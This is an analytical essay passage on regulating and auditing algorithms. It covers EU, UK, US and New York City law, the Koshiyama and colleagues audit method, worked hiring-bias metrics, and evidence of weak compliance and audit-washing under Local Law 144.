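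Existing regulators know their own sectors better. *Regulating Black-Box Medicine* (Price, 2017) argues that the FDA should oversee medical algorithms without dominating the industry, and should require disclosure so that hospitals and insurers can evaluate them too. This relies on buyers with the expertise to do so. Hospitals can test a diagnostic program against their own patients' results, but job applicants have no similar way to check a program that sifts their applications.

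In *Regulating AI and Machine Learning* (2019), Julia Black and Andrew Murray found that states have historically required advance approval for technologies that use scarce public resources or could cause "deep regret", such as loss of life. Radio needed early regulation because the airwaves were limited, while the American telephone business grew for decades before it was regulated. Today the main reason for prior approval is safety. On this basis, an autonomous vehicle should need approval before it goes on the road, but a CV-sifter could be inspected once in use. Tutt's proposal can accommodate this division, since he accepted that other agencies might keep primary responsibility for particular technologies while the new agency supplied expertise.

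Barnett and colleagues also mentioned people who believe that "code is law", meaning that software can enforce rules by itself. Sales explained the appeal when he discussed smart contracts, which are agreements that programs carry out automatically. He said these could reduce the cost of making and policing contracts. Black and Murray give good reason to be wary of this idea. They describe how Western governments hesitated to regulate the internet, and how control passed to a few large platforms instead.

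Code nevertheless enforces simple numerical rules very well. An automatic trading limit would have stopped Knight's router faster than any inspector could. Knight had not installed an adequate limit, although an SEC rule required one, so the firm needed both the code and a regulator willing to check for it.

### The law in December 2026

The EU has come closest to carrying out the programme. Its AI Act treats software for employment decisions as high-risk, but under Article 43 the provider of CV-screening software assesses its own system without an outside assessor. Some biometric systems do need one, and the Commission may extend that requirement to other uses. The EU amended Article 43 in 2026, and the Commission's published text does not yet include the changes.

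These duties were due to take effect in August 2026, but the EU postponed them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products. According to the law firm Cooley, the main reason was that the technical standards were not ready, so companies could not tell how to demonstrate compliance. "Algorithms: Law and Regulation" did not address this problem in 2019 when it supported certification and referred to ISO and IEEE standards as though suitable ones existed. Cooley adds that a system lawfully on the market before the deadline is exempt from the new duties until its design changes significantly. A firm that sells an old sifter therefore has a reason not to change its design.

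Europe's new product liability directive takes effect sooner, applying to products that go on the market after 9 December 2026, according to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products* (2024). According to a recital, which the legal site Lexaris reproduces, software is a product even when customers use it over the internet, and an AI provider counts as a manufacturer. The injured person has to prove that the product was defective, but not that the manufacturer was careless.

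The directive also adapts the product analogy to software that changes. Courts must consider a product's ability to keep learning after sale when deciding whether it is defective. The law firm Reed Smith notes that failing to supply security updates can be a defect, and that companies cannot exclude their liability by contract. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) explains that a company selling an AI agent under its own brand is liable without fault even if the agent is built on another firm's model, so the customer does not have to find out whose model it uses.

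But this liability covers harm to people, not lost money, as ActuIA also points out. Someone hit by an autonomous vehicle could claim under it, but Knight's trading partners could not, and a rejected job applicant who has lost only wages probably could not either. The proposed AI Liability Directive would have helped with some of those claims by making fault easier to prove, but the Commission withdrew it in 2025. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that members of the European Parliament were divided in October 2026 over whether to bring such rules back.

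Britain has no AI act or algorithms regulator. It relies on existing authorities, many of which have powers to examine algorithms in their own fields. A parliamentary committee called for a dedicated bill in September 2026. Prime Minister Andy Burnham has indicated that international principles should come first, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026).

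Tutt's idea has reached the US Congress in a narrower form. Hashim, Irwin and Ford describe three major proposals on frontier models, all of which would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act is the closest to Tutt's idea because it would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would create the regulator without setting binding federal safety standards. The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies to examine models during development.

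## How the proposals became a method for auditing algorithms

An evaluator inside an AI company has to decide which tests to run and how much access to the system to request. Between 2021 and 2024, Treleaven, Barnett and Koshiyama worked on these questions with other researchers and people from industry, and produced a method for auditing algorithms.

### From the 2019 article to the audit papers

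Koshiyama and colleagues posted the first version of *Towards algorithm auditing* in 2021 as a working paper with 20 authors. Two more authors joined them for the 2024 version in *Royal Society Open Science*. In 2022, Koshiyama, Kazim and Treleaven published *Algorithm Auditing* in *Computer*, the magazine that had published the 2019 article. In the abstract, they predicted a new industry that would check algorithms for companies worried about losing money or their reputation.

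The 2021 abstract began with Volkswagen's emissions scandal and Knight Capital. By 2024 the opening examples were a Google program that labelled a Black couple as gorillas, a Microsoft chatbot that posted racist messages, and an Amazon recruiting tool that the company scrapped because it was biased against women.

Koshiyama and colleagues kept much of the 2019 programme, including formal verification, cross-validation, certification, insurance and the claim that algorithms are becoming artificial persons. Their main additions were a fixed set of risks to assess, a scale for how much an auditor may see, and a stage for repairing faults. But they cite the 2019 article only twice, for a general remark about research priorities and for the personhood claim, and they base the audit method on other people's technical research. The shared authors and ideas show continuity, but the citations do not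 show that the 2019 article influenced how anyone audits algorithms.

Koshiyama and some of his co-authors are affiliated with Holistic AI, a London company that sells auditing services. The company offers their paper on a web page that also invites companies to book a call or a demo. Other co-authors come from organisations that might need audits, such as Unilever and the recruitment firm ManpowerGroup. These connections give the authors practical experience, but some of them have a stake in the "exponential growth" they predict for auditing.

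### The four stages and the four risks

The method has four stages: development, assessment, mitigation and assurance. During development, the firm builds its CV-sifter and documents where the old applications came from, which facts about applicants the program uses, and why the firm chose this model. The auditor later relies on these records.

Assessment covers four risks. Robustness is whether the sifter works reliably and resists tampering, for instance by an applicant who hides keywords in a CV. Bias is whether it treats some people or groups unfairly. Explainability is whether the firm can tell a rejected applicant why the sifter rejected them. Privacy is whether the sifter leaks information, for instance by letting an outsider work out from its output that a particular person's CV was in the training data.

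Reducing one risk can increase another. A firm that never records applicants' sex protects their privacy, but its auditor then cannot compare men with women. Work on one risk can also help with another, as when explaining a program's decisions exposes a possible bias. Koshiyama and colleagues describe a program for mortgage applications that did not use the applicant's sex. When they ranked the facts behind its decisions separately for men and women, income and loan amount mattered much more for women.

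Mitigation means repairing the problems the assessment found. The firm might give more weight to under-represented applicants in the training data, train the sifter with a limit on how far results may differ between groups, or adjust its decisions afterwards. The sifter is then assessed again, because a repair that reduces bias may also reduce accuracy. The paper assumes that auditors recommend the repairs but does not specify who should do the second assessment, so an auditor could end up checking their own advice.

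Assurance is the declaration that the system conforms to particular standards, practices or rules. It draws on the technical results and on a review of how the firm manages the system, including who is liable for failures. The authors also recommend "red teaming", in which people attack a system as an enemy would, to find risks that nobody had listed. The resulting documents can support certification and insurance.

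### Measuring bias in hiring

Suppose 100 people from each of two groups apply for a job, and 40 in each group are qualified.

| Selected by the sifter | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified applicants | 28 of 40 (0.70) | 20 of 40 (0.50) |
| Unqualified applicants | 12 of 60 (0.20) | 6 of 60 (0.10) |
| All applicants | 40 of 100 (0.40) | 26 of 100 (0.26) |

An auditor could measure the gap in three ways:

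difference in selection rates = 0.40 − 0.26 = 0.14

ratio of selection rates = 0.26 ÷ 0.40 = 0.65

average odds difference = ½[(0.20 − 0.10) + (0.70 − 0.50)] = 0.15

If the sifter treated the groups identically, the ratio would be 1 and the other two measures would be 0. In one illustration, Koshiyama and colleagues accept a difference in selection rates of up to 0.1 in either direction, so this sifter would fail that test. It would also fail the "four-fifths rule", under which US enforcement agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact. This is a rule of thumb, not the legal standard for discrimination, as Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) explain in *Auditing the Audits*.

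The first two measures need only the sifter's decisions and each applicant's group. The average odds difference also depends on who was qualified, so it can give a very different result. Suppose group A has 40 qualified applicants and group B has 26, and a second sifter selects all of them and nobody else. Its selection rates are again 0.40 and 0.26, so the difference is still 0.14 and the ratio still 0.65. But its average odds difference is 0, because it made no mistakes in either group.

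The average odds difference can also miss unfairness, because two opposite errors can cancel out. If the first sifter had selected 24 unqualified applicants from group B instead of 6, the measure would fall to 0, even though qualified applicants in group B would still be selected less often than those in group A. An auditor should therefore report the two error rates separately. As with cross-validation, past hiring decisions are a poor guide to who was really qualified.

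### How much an auditor may see

Researchers usually describe an auditor's access as either "black box" or "white box". Koshiyama and colleagues replace these two categories with seven levels of access. At higher levels the findings are more detailed and accurate, but the company has to reveal more. The table applies their scale to a CV-sifter and lists the use and type of oversight they match with each level.

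| Level | What the auditor can use | What the auditor can test on a CV-sifter | Typical use | Suitable oversight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Process | Checklists and documents | Whether the developer followed the guidelines | Sales forecasting | Guidelines |
| 2. Model | The running program, with invented CVs | Whether a small change to a CV reverses the decision | Cyber security | External audit or certification |
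| 3. Input | The CVs used to build it | Whether selection rates differ between groups | Recruitment | External audit |
| 4. Outcome | The recorded right answers | Whether error rates differ between groups, and whether accuracy is drifting | Credit scoring | External audit |
| 5. Parameters | The program's adjustable settings | Whether results stay stable when the settings change | Facial recognition | External audit |
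| 6. Learning goal | The objective used in training | How much accuracy the firm would lose by reducing bias | Algorithmic trading | Internal or external audit |
| 7. White box | Everything, including the type of model | Whether the firm chose and built the right model | Self-driving vehicles | Internal audit |

A regulator can use the scale to ask for the lowest level at which a necessary test is possible. But the authors match recruitment with level 3, where an auditor cannot calculate the average odds difference and so could not tell the first sifter above from the one that made no mistakes.

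The entry for self-driving vehicles is harder to defend. These vehicles can kill people, and the authors rightly want auditors to have full access to them. They consider internal auditors more suitable because outsiders would need agreements on confidentiality and intellectual property. But an internal auditor works for the company whose product the audit might delay. Gerchick and colleagues point to another option, proposed by Stephen Casper and other researchers, in which outside auditors run any test they like through an interface without seeing the model's internal numbers. This would protect most of the company's secrets while keeping the auditors independent.

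### What happened in New York

Since July 2023, New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) has allowed employers to use an automated tool to screen applicants only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year and the employer has published a summary of the results. The auditor must not have helped to build or distribute the tool, work for the employer or vendor, or have a financial interest in either. For each group defined by sex, race or both, the auditor calculates an "impact ratio", which is the group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. In the example above, group B's impact ratio is 0.65.

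Koshiyama and colleagues wrote that the law requires level 4 access, and argued that laws like this one implicitly set a minimum level of access. But selection rates need only level 3, since nobody has to know who was qualified. In the city's worked example, a vendor gives the auditor past selection data from several employers, so the auditor may not need to run the tool. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, found that the city's rules leave the auditor to decide how to access the algorithm and what evidence to collect. The text of the rules supports Cen and Alur, as it specifies calculations and types of data but not access.

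The law uses a different measure for tools that give scores, comparing the share of each group that scores above the median. *Local Law 144* (Filippi, Zannone and colleagues, 2023), which Koshiyama co-wrote with three others at Holistic AI, argued that this measure cannot reliably detect bias because it ignores differences elsewhere in the range of scores. For example, if 50 of 100 applicants in each group score above the median, the impact ratio is a perfect 1. But if the ten highest scorers are all in group A and the employer interviews only those ten, nobody from group B gets an interview.

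Few employers published audits. For *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024), 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers in October and November 2023 as job-seekers would, spending up to 30 minutes on each. They found audit reports from 18 employers and the required notices to applicants from 13. The other employers did not necessarily break the law, because it covers a tool only if the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Employers judge for themselves whether they use a tool in any of these ways. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' e-mails, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

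Only nine of the 386 published impact ratios were below 0.8, but employers had reasons to hide bad results. The law does not ban biased tools, so a firm with a ratio of 0.65 could publish it and keep using the tool, but anyone suing the firm for discrimination could then use the ratio as evidence. Wright and colleagues calculated that the fines for ignoring the law could not exceed $547,500 a year, and a discrimination case can cost far more. They also cite interviews in which auditors said that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it.

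Gerchick and colleagues searched until November 2024 and found 44 reports covering 116 audits. Only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies had published one. In this larger collection, 53% of the audits contained at least one impact ratio below 0.8. This is compatible with the earlier finding, because a single audit can contain more than 20 ratios.

Their most damaging finding is that missing data could hide low ratios. In 83% of the audits, some applicants had not given their race or sex. Suppose a sifter selects 40 of 100 known applicants from group A and 36 of 100 from group B, for a ratio of 0.90, but another 50 applicants did not state their group. If all 50 belonged to group B and the sifter rejected them, group B's rate would be 36 ÷ 150 = 0.24, and the ratio would fall to 0.60. Gerchick and colleagues did this calculation for the published audits and found that 70% of the ratios could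 be below 0.8. They acknowledged that this worst case is unlikely. When they assumed the applicants with missing data were distributed like the known ones, the figure was 28%.

The city allows artificial "test data" when there are too few real records. Gerchick and colleagues found some audits that used randomly generated scores and so tested almost nothing. An employer could also rely on an audit that pooled data from other firms and included little or none from the employer itself.

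Holistic AI was one of the two most common auditors in Wright and colleagues' collection, with 20% of the reports. They reported that its audit for the property company Lendlease contained no impact ratios by race. A detailed method does not guarantee a detailed audit, because the auditor depends on the available data and the client may want only what the law requires. In *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025) listed data reliability and the choice of metrics among the problems they met at another auditing firm, Eticas.ai.

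Enforcement was weak too. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of how the city enforced the law in its first two years. The city had checked 32 employers' published audits and found one problem, whereas the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The city relied on complaints to find violations, but 75% of the test calls the Comptroller's staff made to its hotline never reached the right department. The city has since agreed to carry out most of the Comptroller's recommendations.

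New York's experience supports auditing more than it supports this law. A regulator could fix many of these faults without requiring level 7 access if it kept a public register, decided which tools were covered and made auditors account for missing data.

### Audits and false comfort

The European Union requires a broader kind of audit. Under its Digital Services Act, very large online platforms must have their compliance with the Act audited (*Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*, 2024). Koshiyama and colleagues put this requirement at level 1, because auditors assess the platforms' processes for reducing risks. An audit limited to level 1 could confirm that a platform has a procedure for limiting harmful recommendations, but not that the procedure works. *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits* (2024) warns that traditional audit firms may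 standardise the work so heavily that more ambitious technical tests disappear. The paper bases this warning on incentives, not on measurements of the audits' results.

Critics use "audit-washing" to describe weak audits that make a system look safer than it is. Part of the problem is that "audit" can mean either a company's self-assessment or a rigorous independent review, as the German Marshall Fund's *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability* points out. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, objects that industry has led the development of audits and that they place most of the burden on those with the fewest resources. New York's experience partly supports this objection, since job-seekers there had to find an audit report, understand it and decide whether to apply.

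Koshiyama and colleagues anticipated the criticism that audits can give false comfort. They wrote that assurance does not necessarily mean that a system complies with laws outside the framework used for the audit. A New York audit, for instance, does not cover age or disability. This caveat is honest, but it protects only people who read it. Gerchick and colleagues found a vendor claiming that its audit had ensured that its screening features were "not influenced by any biases". They also found a dashboard that rated every result green, although the audit had used only test data. Koshiyama and colleagues recommend red, amber and green ratings, which are easy to read but leave no room for such caveats.

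Even with these problems, a compulsory audit may be better than none. Groves noted in *Code & conduct* (June 2024) that most AI systems did not have to be independently tested for the range of risks they can pose.

The US government is now encouraging outside audits of the most advanced models. On 3 December 2026, officials from President Trump's AI task force met Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Stan (2026) reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the six companies agreed to hire external safety auditors by 31 December and set January dates for control standards and board reviews. The auditors are therefore due before the standards. The agreement is nonbinding, according to a Semafor report quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task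 Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026).
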